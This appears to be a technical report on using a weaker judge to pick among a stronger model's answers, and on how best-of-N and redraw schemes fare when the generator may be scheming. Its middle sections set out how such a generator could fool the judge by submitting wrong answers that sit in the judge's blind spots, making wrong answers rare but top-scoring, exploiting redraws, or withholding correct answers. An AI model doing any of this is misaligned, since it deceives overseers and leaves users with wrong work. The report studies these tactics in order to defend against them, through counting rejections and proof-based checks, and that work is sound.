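# Selecting Outputs with a Weak Judge When the Generator May Be Trying to Mislead It

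## Choosing among a stronger model's answers with a weaker judge

One common way to oversee an AI model is to ask it the same question several times and have a less capable judge choose which answer to use. The stronger model is called the generator, and its answers are called candidates. The judge can be a smaller language model, a person, or a program such as a software test suite. It has no answer key, and it gives each candidate either a score or a yes or no.

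Developers mostly use this arrangement to turn extra computing time into more accurate answers. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) mentions that Anthropic's Claude 4 relied on a version of it in a "high compute" mode. Another use is oversight, where the generator has not been shown to be safe and users have better reason to trust the weaker judge. A strong generator might then write answers that exploit the judge's mistakes. The standard theory assumes that the generator makes mistakes but doesn't try to mislead the judge, so that theory is the natural baseline.

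### Why draw many answers

Coverage is the chance that at least one of N candidates is correct. If the candidates are independent and each has the same chance p of being correct, coverage is 1 − (1 − p)^N. A generator that is right 30% of the time has a coverage of 83% with five candidates and 97% with ten.

Real problems differ in difficulty, which makes repeated sampling less effective than the average success rate suggests. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) examines Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on 128 problems from the MATH benchmark of competition mathematics. The model solves a problem 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries would produce at least one correct answer on 96% of them. The actual coverage is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128. With more tries, coverage eventually reaches 98%, but the accuracy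 of a majority vote among the samples stays near 43%. With enough samples, a correct answer is nearly always among them, and the hard part is picking it out.

Using a weak judge to choose among a stronger model's answers relies on answers being easier to check than to produce. For example, it is hard to find the prime factors of a large number but trivial to check them by multiplying them together. *The Future of Facts* (2026) distinguishes this computational gap from a factual one, familiar from the psychology of memory, in which most people find it easier to pick a name from a list than to recall it. Some direct evidence also supports weak judges. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) found that a large generator with a small judge did much better than a small generator with a large judge. They suspected that the small judge used fairly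 coarse rules of thumb.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) notes that when the judge gives an approximate opinion rather than an exact check, using it to choose an answer raises the expected quality but guarantees nothing. According to *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), checking an answer is easier than producing one, but that advantage does not extend to building the checker. Checking takes little effort once somebody has written down what counts as correct, and any weakness in that specification carries over into every later verdict.

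Judges vary a good deal in how often they pick a correct candidate when there is one. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that on GSM-Plus, a set of school-level mathematics problems, going from one candidate to eight raised coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct candidate, from 49.1% to 83.6%. A judge that compared the candidates in pairs picked a correct one 75.5% of the time. A critic that scored them one by one did so 62.8% of the time, which is worse than the 66.9% of a plain majority vote. On 92.6% of the problems, several candidates tied for the critic's top score, so its scores rarely identified a single best candidate.

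### Best-of-N and accept-or-redraw

Best-of-N fixes the number of candidates, N, in advance. The generator produces the candidates, the judge scores each one, and the system returns the one with the highest score, breaking ties at random.

Accept-or-redraw, which statisticians call rejection sampling, sets a pass mark instead. The generator produces one candidate at a time, and the system returns the first one the judge accepts. If the budget runs out before the judge accepts any, the system returns nothing.

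Best-of-N is convenient because all the draws can run in parallel. Accept-or-redraw wastes less compute because it stops at the first answer that passes. Dorner and colleagues proved that, under weak assumptions, accept-or-redraw is more accurate for the same average compute, and that the two methods approach the same accuracy as compute grows without limit.

Two numbers describe the judge here. Its true-acceptance rate is the share of correct answers that it accepts, and its false-acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Let a be the chance that a single draw is correct and the judge accepts it, and let s be the chance that the judge accepts a draw at all, right or wrong. The procedure succeeds on the k-th draw if the judge rejects the first k − 1 candidates and then accepts a correct one, which has probability (1 − s)^(k−1) × a. Adding this up over the N permitted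 draws gives:

success = a/s × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The part in brackets is the chance that the judge accepts at least one answer within the budget. The fraction a/s is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and it doesn't depend on the number of draws. Iyengar proves that the same formula holds for a system that makes all N draws and then picks at random among the accepted answers.

Suppose a generator is right on 30% of draws, and a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. The share of draws where the judge accepts a right answer is a = 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. It accepts a wrong answer on 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 of draws, so the total share accepted is s = 0.34. The fraction of accepted answers that are right is a/s, or about 0.79.

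| Draws allowed | Coverage | Returns a correct answer | Returns a wrong answer | Returns nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 27.0% | 7.0% | 66.0% |
| 5 | 83.2% | 69.5% | 18.0% | 12.5% |
| 10 | 97.2% | 78.2% | 20.3% | 1.6% |
| No limit | 100% | 79.4% | 20.6% | 0% |

Success rises from 27% to about 70% with five draws, but cannot exceed 79% however many are allowed. Wrong answers also rise, from 7% to almost 21% at the limit. In this model, extra draws replace "no answer" with answers, roughly four in five of which are right. Most of this happens early, since with no limit on draws the judge accepts an answer after just under three on average (1/s).

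Whether this is a good trade depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the net benefit in the example is slightly negative at every N, so it is better not to use the system.

The ceiling depends on the judge only through the ratio of its acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers. In the example, the odds that a draw is correct are 3 to 7, and a judge with a ratio of nine raises them to 27 to 7, which gives a ceiling of 79%. Actual judges can have much lower ratios. Across eight language-model judges on MATH-500, a subset of MATH, Iyengar reports that the average judge accepted 93% of correct answers and 51% of wrong ones. With those rates, the ceiling in the example drops to about 44%. Consulting more judges didn't solve the problem, because a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight.

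A strict judge can do better than a lenient one even if it rejects many correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites a mathematics reward model (a model trained to score answers) that accepts 2.0% of incorrect responses and rejects 39.2% of correct ones. In the example, these rates would limit the accuracy of accepted answers to about 93%, and each accepted answer would take around five draws.

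The 2.0% false-acceptance rate was measured on synthetic corruptions, so it may not hold for the wrong answers a generator actually produces. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) argues that testers must use the generator's own errors, because a judge can be excellent at catching random mistakes and still miss the ones its generator tends to make. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge each other's answers to mathematics, knowledge and reasoning problems, and found that strong generators' errors were harder to detect than weak generators' errors. A false-acceptance rate therefore applies only to a particular pair of judge and generator, and has to be measured again whenever the generator changes.

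### When more candidates make the choice worse

On a single problem with a fixed pass mark, extra draws never lower the chance of success, but with best-of-N they can. Each additional candidate raises the score needed to win, so the choice depends increasingly on how the judge behaves at the top of its scale. If the judge is unreliable there, true quality can fall while the winning score keeps rising, which is called overoptimisation.

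In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues trained judges to score solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. Accuracy improved with the number of candidates up to about 400, then began to drop. They attributed the drop to a wide enough search finding "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier", although nothing in the experiment was intended to mislead the judges.

In *Inference Scaling FLaws*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied the limits of resampling until a judge accepts an answer. They used ordinary unit tests to judge computer programs and a much larger test suite to determine whether the programs were correct. When they added a penalty for wrong programs that passed the unit tests, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing was free. With a penalty four times the benefit of a correct program, it was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison.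 The reason is again that tasks vary in difficulty. Easy tasks get a passing program within a few attempts, and in the remaining tasks a passing program is more likely to be wrong.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) gives the fullest account of why best-of-N performance starts to fall as N grows. It models selection as a competition between the right and wrong answers among the N candidates, in which the system succeeds only if the best-scoring right answer beats the best-scoring wrong one. As N grows, the average scores of the two groups stop mattering, and the outcome depends on how far the upper tail of each group's scores reaches.

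Suppose the judge's scores follow a bell curve in each group, with mean μ_c and spread (standard deviation) σ_c for correct answers, and μ_w and σ_w for wrong ones. The highest of n draws from a bell curve lies roughly σ√(2 log n) above its mean. With few candidates that term is small, and the group with the higher mean tends to win. With many candidates the term dominates, and the group with the wider spread wins, whatever its mean. So if right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, best-of-N first improves and then gets worse, and in the limit it almost always returns a wrong answer. The wrong side catches up at about

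n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

candidates. This number is extremely sensitive to the spreads. With means one unit apart and spreads of 1 and 1.5, it is about 7. Reduce the larger spread to 1.25 and it is about 3,000.

As the number of candidates, n, grows, accuracy can follow four patterns: it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then recover. Going from one candidate to two helps if a random right answer outscores a random wrong one more than half the time. With many candidates, the result depends on whether the upper tail of scores extends further for right answers or for wrong ones. Even when it extends further for right answers, the failure rate under normally distributed scores shrinks like a power of n, much more slowly than the exponential decrease that a perfect judge would give.

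Yano and colleagues checked this against real scores by running leading reward models on an existing collection of 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairings of a mathematics or programming problem with a generator. Right answers had the higher mean score in about 89% of cases, wrong answers often had the wider spread, and some of the accuracy curves rose and then fell. These results fit the theory reasonably well, though the close numerical agreement comes from simulated bell curves. The analysis assumes independent draws, and the formula for n* gives roughly the point where the two maxima meet, which is not exactly where accuracy peaks. Yano and colleagues also offer a rule for stopping early, one of several remedies for overoptimisation.

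Choosing among more answers with an imperfect judge may only slow the improvement in quality, or it may eventually reverse it. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) simulates a judge whose scores have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality, and finds that best-of-N still delivers about half the gain of a sound judge, even with 4,096 candidates. The overall correlation isn't enough to predict whether quality will decline, because that depends on how score and quality are related in the tails of their distributions.

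Dorner and colleagues proved that one generally cannot predict results at high budgets from results at low ones. Accuracy depends on how the judge treats the lowest-scoring candidates when the pass mark is low and the highest-scoring candidates when it is high, and a judge can handle one group well and the other badly. Two judges may perform identically over the first few draws, after which one stops improving while the other continues towards perfect accuracy.

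### Three kinds of generator

The formulas above assume that, on a given problem, the generator's chance of being right and the judge's chance of accepting a wrong answer stay the same from draw to draw. This describes a generator whose errors are random in the loose sense that nothing steers them toward the judge's blind spots. They can still cluster there, as the MATH-500 answers that fooled most of the eight judges did.

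If developers trained the generator on the judge's score, its answers will more often contain whatever the judge rewards, including errors the judge misses. This training is similar to selecting answers with the judge. Dorner and colleagues show that as the penalty for departing from the original model shrinks to zero, the best possible policy under such training approaches the distribution of answers that accept-or-redraw produces.

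*Proof-Carrying Cognition* therefore requires a judge to be robust under optimisation as well as accurate and efficient, so that a generator trained against it cannot systematically earn reward for false claims. According to the paper, only formal checks such as proof checkers, program execution and the rules of a game currently meet this standard, while human raters, reward models and language-model judges all fail under enough optimisation pressure. *Checking the Checkers* gives one measure of how far a score can drift from the substance of the responses. When a model was trained against a judge of its reasoning steps, 43% of the gain in score disappeared once the responses were rephrased.

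Still, a generator of this sort need not know the right answer or anything about the judge. It has learned habits that get rewarded. People who work on oversight worry about a different case, in which the generator knows the right answer and wants the judge to accept a wrong one. That would be scheming, which means deliberately misleading overseers in pursuit of goals the developers did not intend. A model is untrusted if nobody has shown that it is free of scheming, whether or not it schemes.

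If the generator is scheming, the chance p in the formula that a draw is correct no longer reflects its ability, because it may deliberately give wrong answers to questions it could answer correctly. It may also do this more or less often on questions that matter to its goals than on those where p was measured. The judge's false-acceptance rate on the generator's ordinary mistakes becomes much less relevant than how often the judge accepts wrong answers that the generator picked because they would pass. That rate is at most the worst-case false-acceptance rate, the highest that any generator of the same strength could achieve against this judge. The draws also need not be independent.

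If the generator is fallible but not scheming, drawing more answers helps up to a ceiling, which we can find with a labelled trial. A judge much weaker than the generator can still be worth having. These conclusions may not all hold if the generator is scheming.

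## The case that more sampling helps an adversarial generator

The judge is in place before the generator writes anything, so a scheming generator can favour the wrong answers most likely to pass. According to the worst-case argument, this means that a judge that filters honest mistakes well may be worthless against a schemer, and that drawing more samples can make things worse.

### Average and worst-case false acceptance

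Let A(w) be the chance that the judge accepts a particular wrong answer w, and let q(w) be the share of the generator's wrong answers that are w. The false-acceptance rate in a trial is then a weighted average:

average rate = sum over all wrong answers w of q(w) × A(w)

The judge determines A(w), but the generator determines the weights, so it can put all the weight on whichever wrong answer has the highest A(w) among those it can find. The worst-case false-acceptance rate for a generator of a given strength is that answer's A(w).

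A judge may accept wrong answers chosen to mislead it far more often than it accepts ordinary mistakes. Suppose it always accepts a particular 2% of wrong answers and accepts the rest 3% of the time. Testing it on ordinary mistakes would give a false-acceptance rate of about 5%, but a generator that can tell which answers are in that 2% can get a wrong answer accepted every time.

Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, study the extreme case of this for automatic controllers. An unverified system, such as a language-model planner, proposes actions, and a gate lets each one through or hands over to a safe fallback. They prove that the highest chance any generator has of getting a bad action through equals the chance that the gate's set of admissible actions contains at least one bad action. The worst-case generator can see this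 set and proposes a bad action whenever there is one in it, so the error rate on a typical candidate doesn't appear in the result.

This is a demanding standard for a judge of written answers. If a judge always gives the same verdict on the same text, it either accepts some wrong answer to a question or accepts none. A generator with unlimited ability would find any wrong answer the judge accepts, so the judge's false-acceptance rate on that question would be either 100% or zero. Open questions have a huge number of possible wrong answers, and a judge that works by general impression will probably accept at least one of them. The definition specifies a given strength because a real generator may not be able to find that answer.

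### When judging gains nothing

Suppose 10% of the generator's answers are wrong and the judge accepts 90% of the correct ones. Out of 1,000 answers, the judge accepts 810 of the 900 correct ones. If it also accepts 5% of the wrong answers, 5 of the 815 accepted answers are wrong, or about 0.6%. If it accepts 90% of the wrong answers, 90 of the 900 accepted answers are wrong, or 10%, which is the same share the user would have had with no judge.

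| False-acceptance rate | Wrong answers among those accepted |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 5.8% |
| 90% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 11.0% |

The effect of selection again depends on the ratio of the judge's true-acceptance rate to its false-acceptance rate, because acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by this ratio. When the false-acceptance rate is 5%, the ratio is 18 and the odds rise from 9:1 to 162:1. When it is 90%, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. Aksu (2026) proves this rule in *Odds Law*, assuming that the judge's errors are independent of the generator, given whether the answer is correct. Scheming breaks this assumption, so a user who wants a guarantee has to use the worst-case false-acceptance rate in the formula. Selection is then sure to help only if the judge's true-acceptance rate exceeds that worst-case rate.

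Aksu points out that a judge with a ratio below one is still informative, because one can reverse its verdicts. This works if the judge's errors are fixed, but it fails against a schemer because the reversed judge accepts whatever the original rejected, including obvious mistakes that are easy to write.

Wan and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the worst case. Suppose an action is safe in one situation and unsafe in another, and δ measures how well the gate's information separates the two. δ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the two situations in the probability of any event the gate could observe. The gate's chance of admitting the action when it is unsafe is at least its chance of admitting it when it is safe, minus δ. The judge is the gate in this report's setting, so if a generator can write wrong answers that look almost the same to the judge as correct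 ones, the judge has to accept both at almost the same rate. If it accepts 90% of the correct answers and δ is 0.1, it accepts at least 80% of those wrong answers. It can accept fewer of them only by also rejecting more correct answers or by getting information that better separates the two.

### What extra draws do

Suppose that a generator draws 20 answers, all wrong, and that each passes the judge independently 5% of the time. The judge rejects all 20 with probability 0.95^20, or about 36%, so it has about a 64% chance of accepting at least one. Wan and colleagues do the same calculation for a gate that tests each proposed action against its own noisy measurement, and get 40% for 10 draws and 92% for 50.

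They stress that nobody has to intend this, because retrying is enough if every candidate is bad. For an honest generator, every candidate is bad only when the question is beyond its ability, since on other questions a correct answer usually turns up early and ends the search. A scheming generator can make every candidate bad on any question.

The 64% also assumes that the candidates pass or fail independently. If all 20 pass or fail together, the chance stays at 5%. If each passes in a separate 5% of cases, together they cover every case, and one is certain to pass. In general, when k candidates each have a pass rate of α, the chance that a wrong answer gets through is at most kα, or 1 if that is smaller. A generator that can see its earlier rejections or plan its draws together may be able to move towards this limit.

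Best-of-N has a different weakness, because it selects the top-scoring answer, however rarely the generator produces it. Suppose 99% of draws are correct and the other 1% are wrong answers that outscore every correct one. Best-of-100 returns a wrong answer whenever the sample contains one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

| Draws | All draws wrong, each passing 5% of the time: a wrong answer gets accepted | 1% of draws wrong but top-scoring: best-of-N returns a wrong answer |
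|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 9.6% |
| 20 | 64.2% | 18.2% |
| 50 | 92.3% | 39.5% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 63.4% |

The second generator would look excellent in a trial. A user who checked 100 single draws would find no wrong answers 37% of the time, and usually one or two otherwise.

Accept-or-redraw handles this second generator much better, because a pass mark gives no extra credit for a high score. Even if the judge accepts all of its wrong answers and 90% of its correct ones, only 1.1% of accepted answers are wrong, however many draws are allowed. Iyengar proves that as the number of candidates grows, the accuracy of best-of-N approaches the share of answers at the very top of the judge's scale that are correct. A schemer that controls the top of the scale can therefore push best-of-N's accuracy towards zero while answering correctly nearly all the time.

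### Best-of-N raises any probability at most N-fold

Best-of-N can make any kind of output, including a harmful one, at most N times as likely as it is in a single draw, however bad the judge is. It can return such an output only if at least one of the N candidates is of that kind. If a single draw produces one with probability p, the probability that at least one of N draws does cannot exceed Np, because the probability that any of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities.

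The exact distribution shows when selection comes close to this limit. In Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, F(y) is the chance that a single draw scores no higher than the output y, and F⁻(y) is the chance that it scores strictly lower. If no two outputs tie, best-of-n returns y when all n draws score no higher than y and they don't all score lower, which gives

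probability of returning y = F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n

The difference F(y) − F⁻(y) is the probability p of drawing y once. The right-hand side factorises into p times a sum of n terms, each at most one, so it is at most np. For the output with the highest score, F is 1 and F⁻ is 1 − p, so the formula becomes 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is very nearly np when p is much smaller than 1/n. Selection therefore makes rare, top-scoring outputs almost n times as likely, and a schemer would want its wrong answers to be outputs of this kind.

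Average measures of how far selection changes a model's behaviour can be small even when selection makes one rare output much more likely. A common one is the KL divergence, the average logarithm of the factor by which selection raises the probability of the outputs it returns. Earlier papers gave its value for best-of-n as exactly log n − (n − 1)/n, but Beirami and colleagues showed that this is only an upper bound. For 100 candidates the bound is about 3.6, which many developers would consider a modest departure from the original model, yet selection could still make one rare output nearly 100 times as likely.

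The benefit of sampling more candidates also levels off sooner than the maximum risk of a harmful output. Beirami and colleagues prove that the winner among n candidates beats a single fresh draw, by the judge's scores, at most n/(n + 1) of the time. Going from ten candidates to a hundred raises this limit from 91% to 99%, while the upper bound on the probability of a harmful output rises tenfold.

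The N-fold bound can seem reassuring. If a disastrous output has a probability of one in a billion, best-of-100 raises that probability to at most one in ten million. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, announced in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), relies on a similar idea. It picks an action at random from the top-scoring fraction q of a base distribution, rather than taking the highest-scoring action. This multiplies the probability of any action by at most 1/q, which is ten when q is 10%.

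Such a guarantee depends on how rare disastrous actions are in the base distribution. If the base is a record of what careful people did, these actions may well be rare enough that a tenfold increase doesn't matter. If the base is the untrusted generator, nobody knows how small p is, and a schemer can choose it. A generator that expects best-of-N needs to give wrong answers in only about one draw in N to have one selected 63% of the time. As the user draws more candidates, the generator can make its wrong answers rarer, which makes them harder to find by checking single draws.

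### Redrawing, or treating a rejection as evidence

When a judge rejects an answer, the usual procedure discards it and draws another, so the generator is not penalized for the rejection. A user could instead stop, return no answer, and count the rejection as evidence about the generator.

With up to 20 draws per question, the generator whose draws are all wrong and pass 5% of the time gets a wrong answer accepted on 64% of questions. If the user gives up on a question after one rejection, that falls to 5%. If the user stops using the generator altogether after its first rejection, it gets about 0.05 wrong answers accepted in total, on average.

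The last rule is too strict for most purposes, because honest generators also have answers rejected. If a generator is right 90% of the time, and the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, 18.5% of the generator's answers are rejected and it would last five or six questions on average. A more patient user can treat each rejection as evidence, since it is about five times as likely from the all-wrong generator (95%) as from the honest one (18.5%). If the user starts with a 1% suspicion that the generator is all-wrong, one rejection raises it to 5%, two to 21% and three to 58%. A system that only redraws ignores this evidence, and could return the twentieth answer after 19 rejections in a row.

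This calculation leaves out question difficulty. If a question is too hard for the generator, its honest attempts will also fail, so repeated rejections on that question are little evidence of motive. Rejections are better evidence when they occur on questions the generator has handled well before, or when they cluster on questions where a scheming generator would have something to gain.

Some existing systems learn from rejections, but they use them to judge a generator's competence. Iyengar tested a planner that updates its estimate of each generator's success rate after every rejection, then decides which generator and which problem to try next. On a set of competition programming problems, with the unspent budget shared across problems, this raised success by about half a percentage point over a fixed plan, and most of that gain came from stopping at the first accepted answer. The information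 in a rejection may therefore not be very useful when generators merely make mistakes. It could be much more useful when one of them might be scheming, because it would help decide whether to use that generator at all.

A schemer can respond by misbehaving less often. If it gives wrong answers on only 1% of questions, the extra rejections are hard to see against an honest generator's 18.5% rejection rate. But without redraws it then succeeds on only one question in 2,000, compared with roughly one in 156 if it gets 20 attempts each time. Refusing to redraw is therefore useful even when the extra rejections are too few to expose the schemer, though it also means honest generators leave more questions unanswered. Safeguards that redraw suspicious actions from an untrusted model likewise help only if the check passes that model's good actions more often than the bad ones it would choose to submit.

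### Asking the judge again

An obvious remedy for a weak judge is to require each answer to pass several times. If wrong answers pass 5% of the time and the errors are independent, 0.25% pass twice and about 0.01% pass three times. Correct answers still pass three times in a row 73% of the time. Aksu proves that each independent check multiplies the odds that a passing answer is correct, so the number of checks needed grows only with the logarithm of the desired reliability.

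A judge could also show the same 5% rate because it always accepts 5% of wrong answers and never accepts the rest. Requiring three passes then doesn't help, because a wrong answer that passes once passes every time. A single-pass trial can't distinguish this judge from one that accepts each wrong answer with 5% probability. Against a schemer, the random judge's worst-case rate is 5% on a single reading and falls towards zero with repetition, while the consistent judge's is 100% however many times it reads the answer.

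Aksu's explanation is that no series of checks that all rely on the same evidence can do better than the best possible decision from that evidence. Repetition can average out random noise in the judge's reading, but it can't supply a fact that the judge lacks or correct an error that it makes every time. Using different judges has the same limit if they share blind spots. In Aksu's model of a committee, a correlation of 0.1 between members' votes means that a thousand members are about as informative as ten independent ones. If some circumstances make most members wrong together, adding more members doesn't remove those errors.

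Iyengar measured this on MATH-500 by sending each call to one of the eight language-model judges at random. Taking the majority of nine calls instead of one raised the acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but also that of wrong answers, from 50.7% to 53.4%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, nine calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the ceiling on accuracy for 86% of the questions. Repetition amplifies the judges' majority verdict, which on GPQA was more often right about the wrong answers.

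None of those answers came from a generator trying to mislead the judges. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of the eight judges, and each of these would win a majority of nine random calls at least 95% of the time. A schemer that could recognise which of its ordinary mistakes fall in that third could submit those, and the panel would accept them about as readily as it accepts correct answers.

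*Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a system in which a challenger tests a claim about an AI workflow by rerunning the workflow, and accepts the claim if it is close enough to the new results. No number of reruns helped against dishonest claims that already met a fixed threshold. More runs give a better estimate of the claim's distance from the results, but if the true distance is within the threshold, a better estimate only confirms the acceptance. Extra runs would expose a false claim whose typical distance is beyond the threshold, but none of the dishonest claims in the experiment were like that.

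### Answers the generator withholds

A judge can choose only among the answers it gets. If the generator could solve a problem but never offers the solution, coverage is zero and even a perfect judge has no correct answer to choose.

Partial withholding also makes an ordinary judge's acceptances less reliable. In the earlier example, with 90% of answers correct and acceptance rates of 90% and 5%, only 0.6% of accepted answers were wrong. Suppose the generator instead gives correct answers 10% of the time and makes no effort to fool the judge. Out of 1,000 answers, the judge accepts 90 of the 100 correct ones and 45 of the 900 wrong ones, so a third of the accepted answers are wrong, even though the judge's ratio is still 18. The user may also be unable to tell whether the generator is withholding correct answers or the questions are hard.

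A generator that isn't trying to mislead can also leave a judge with no honest answer to choose. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) built tasks in which the supplied documents don't support the conclusion that the question demands, so an honest answer has to say so. In one experiment, a model answered 18 of these tasks five times each, without being told to mislead. On five of the tasks, none of its answers was honest, so, as Qin and colleagues observe, no selection method could have recovered one. Nothing suggests that this model was deliberately withholding good answers. Selection would fail in the same way for a model that did, but that model could decide which questions get no good answer.

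Drawing more samples helps when the generator is trying to answer well and has some small chance of success on each attempt, but not when it is deliberately withholding good answers. In that case, a second source of answers might help, or evidence from elsewhere that the generator can do better.

### Can the generator predict the judge?

The main objection to this argument is that it assumes the generator has information it may not have. The generators in the proof by Wan and colleagues can inspect the hidden state of the world, the random noise in the measurements and the list of actions that the gate will admit, and can coordinate over time. Wan and colleagues call this class "deliberately extreme". It suits their purpose, because a gate that is safe against every such generator is safe against any real one. But a judge that fails against such a generator may still work well against one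 that has had no exposure to the judge, keeps no record of its earlier draws and has to guess what will pass.

Qin and colleagues' results show that this may matter a lot. In their main experiment, models wrote rubrics, which are lists of scoring criteria for a judge to apply. An attacking model read each rubric and tried to score well regardless of honesty. On 45 tasks chosen for their difficulty, it produced a dishonest answer that scored at least as well as an honest one 36% to 98% of the time, depending on which of eleven models wrote the rubric. On 150 unselected tasks, the range was 8% to 26%. In the smaller experiment, the model never saw the rubric, and selecting by rubric score picked an honest answer on all 13 tasks where the model gave at least one.

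The contrast is suggestive, but it doesn't isolate the effect of prediction, because the attacker had both a view of the rubric and instructions to beat it, while the other model had neither. Thirteen successes out of thirteen are also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 20%. The attack rates also depend heavily on how one decides which answers are dishonest. Changing only that step moved the rate for one set of rubrics between 33% and 76%. Later sections cover how much a motive to mislead adds in experiments and whether anyone can estimate the worst case for a real model.

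Still, the objection doesn't show that judging gains nothing unless the generator can predict the judge very well. Suppose a schemer can identify a wrong answer that is certain to pass on one question in five, and otherwise submits one that passes 5% of the time. The judge then accepts 24% of its wrong answers. If 10% of answers are wrong and the judge accepts 90% of the correct ones, about 2.9% of accepted answers are wrong. This is nearly five times the figure for ordinary mistakes, but much lower than the 10% without a judge. To make the judge worthless, the schemer would have to identify a sure pass on almost 90% of questions.

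The claim about extra draws assumes much less knowledge of the judge. The generator in the 64% example can't predict the judge. It writes different wrong answers, each with a one-in-twenty chance of fooling the judge, and every redraw raises the chance that one of them will. In best-of-N, the selection step itself searches for the candidate the judge scores highest. A large sampling budget can therefore substitute for knowledge of the judge, so a user who relies on the generator's ignorance has a reason to keep the budget small.

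A generator that can't predict the judge has to guess, and many of its wrong answers will be rejected. Those rejections are evidence against the generator, but if the system discards them, the generator can guess without penalty. Keeping the judge's workings private and counting rejections are therefore complementary, but both depend on the generator remaining unable to predict the judge as the generator becomes more capable. Proof-based methods aim to remove that dependence by using a check that accepts no wrong answer, whoever wrote it.

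## The case that proofs and opponents can protect a weak judge

A weak judge doesn't have to work out for itself whether an answer is right if the generator must supply evidence that the judge can check. Since the 1980s, theorists of computation have shown that such evidence lets a judge check some claims far beyond its own ability, even when the generator, which they call the prover, is trying to deceive it, so on this view the kind of evidence a judge demands matters more than how weak the judge is.

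### Completeness and soundness

In an interactive proof, a prover tries to convince a judge that a claim is true, and the judge may ask questions that it picks at random. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, state the two standard conditions for a valid proof system, each with a permitted error:

completeness: if the claim is true, the judge accepts the honest prover's proof with probability at least 1 − ε_c

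soundness: if the claim is false, the judge rejects it with probability at least 1 − ε_s, whatever the prover does

The completeness and soundness errors must add up to less than one. Completeness requires only that some prover can convince the judge of true claims, while soundness must hold against every possible prover, including one that knows exactly how the judge works.

The worst-case false-acceptance rate is at most ε_s, and a helpful prover can count on a true-acceptance rate of at least 1 − ε_c. Selection is sure to help against a schemer exactly when the true-acceptance rate exceeds the worst-case false-acceptance rate, which holds if ε_s + ε_c < 1.

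The guarantee applies to each claim separately, and the probabilities come from the judge's own random choices. A judge that makes the same mistakes every time is therefore not sound, even if those mistakes are rare.

### Checking a matrix product

In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds described a check that meets both conditions. Multiplying two n × n matrices A and B by the textbook method takes about n³ multiplications, but multiplying a matrix by a vector takes only n². Suppose a prover claims that AB = C. The judge flips a coin to set each entry of a vector r to 0 or 1. It then computes A(Br) and Cr, and rejects the claim if they differ.

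A correct product always passes. If C is wrong, the error matrix D = AB − C has a nonzero entry in some row i and column j. C passes only if every entry of Dr is zero. With all the coin flips fixed except the one for r_j, changing r_j from 0 to 1 changes the i-th entry of Dr by that nonzero error, so the entry can be zero for at most one of the two values. Each test therefore misses a wrong product with probability at most 1/2, and k independent tests all miss it with probability at most 1/2^k.

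| Tests per product | Chance of missing a wrong product, at most | Chance that any of 1,000 wrong products passes, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | nearly 100% |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 62% |
| 20 | about 1 in a million | 0.1% |
| 30 | about 1 in a billion | about 1 in a million |

For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, the judge needs about nine billion multiplications to run 30 tests, about 1% of the trillion that the textbook method takes. An adversary with a thousand attempts has only about a one-in-a-million chance of success.

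The bound holds for any generator because the judge flips its coins after the prover has committed to C. Even a prover that knows the method and has unlimited computing power can't tailor its errors to vectors that haven't been chosen yet. If it knew the 30 vectors in advance, it could pass the check with a wrong C whenever the matrix had more than 30 columns, because it could always find a nonzero error matrix that turns all 30 vectors into zero. The judge therefore needs fresh, hidden coin flips for every attempt.

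A fixed learned judge, such as a language model with frozen weights, lacks this protection, because a prover that finds one of its mistakes can exploit that mistake again. Developers can randomize the verdicts by sampling the judge's output, but unlike Freivalds' check, this method has not been proven to give every wrong answer a substantial chance of rejection.

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan developed the general idea in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989). Their program checker tests a program's output on one input, and can run the program on other inputs to do so. If the program is correct on every input, the checker almost always approves the output. If the output is wrong, the checker almost always reports a fault, whatever caused the error.

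One of their examples concerns graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. Suppose a program reports that two graphs have different structures. The checker secretly picks one of them, shuffles the labels on its points, and asks the program whether the shuffled graph has the same structure as the first graph. If the two graphs differ, a correct program answers yes when the checker picked the first and no when it picked the second. If they have the same structure, the program can't tell which one the checker picked, so its answer fails to match the pick half the time, which exposes the error. The checker never needs a short written proof that the graphs differ, and nobody knows whether such a proof always exists.

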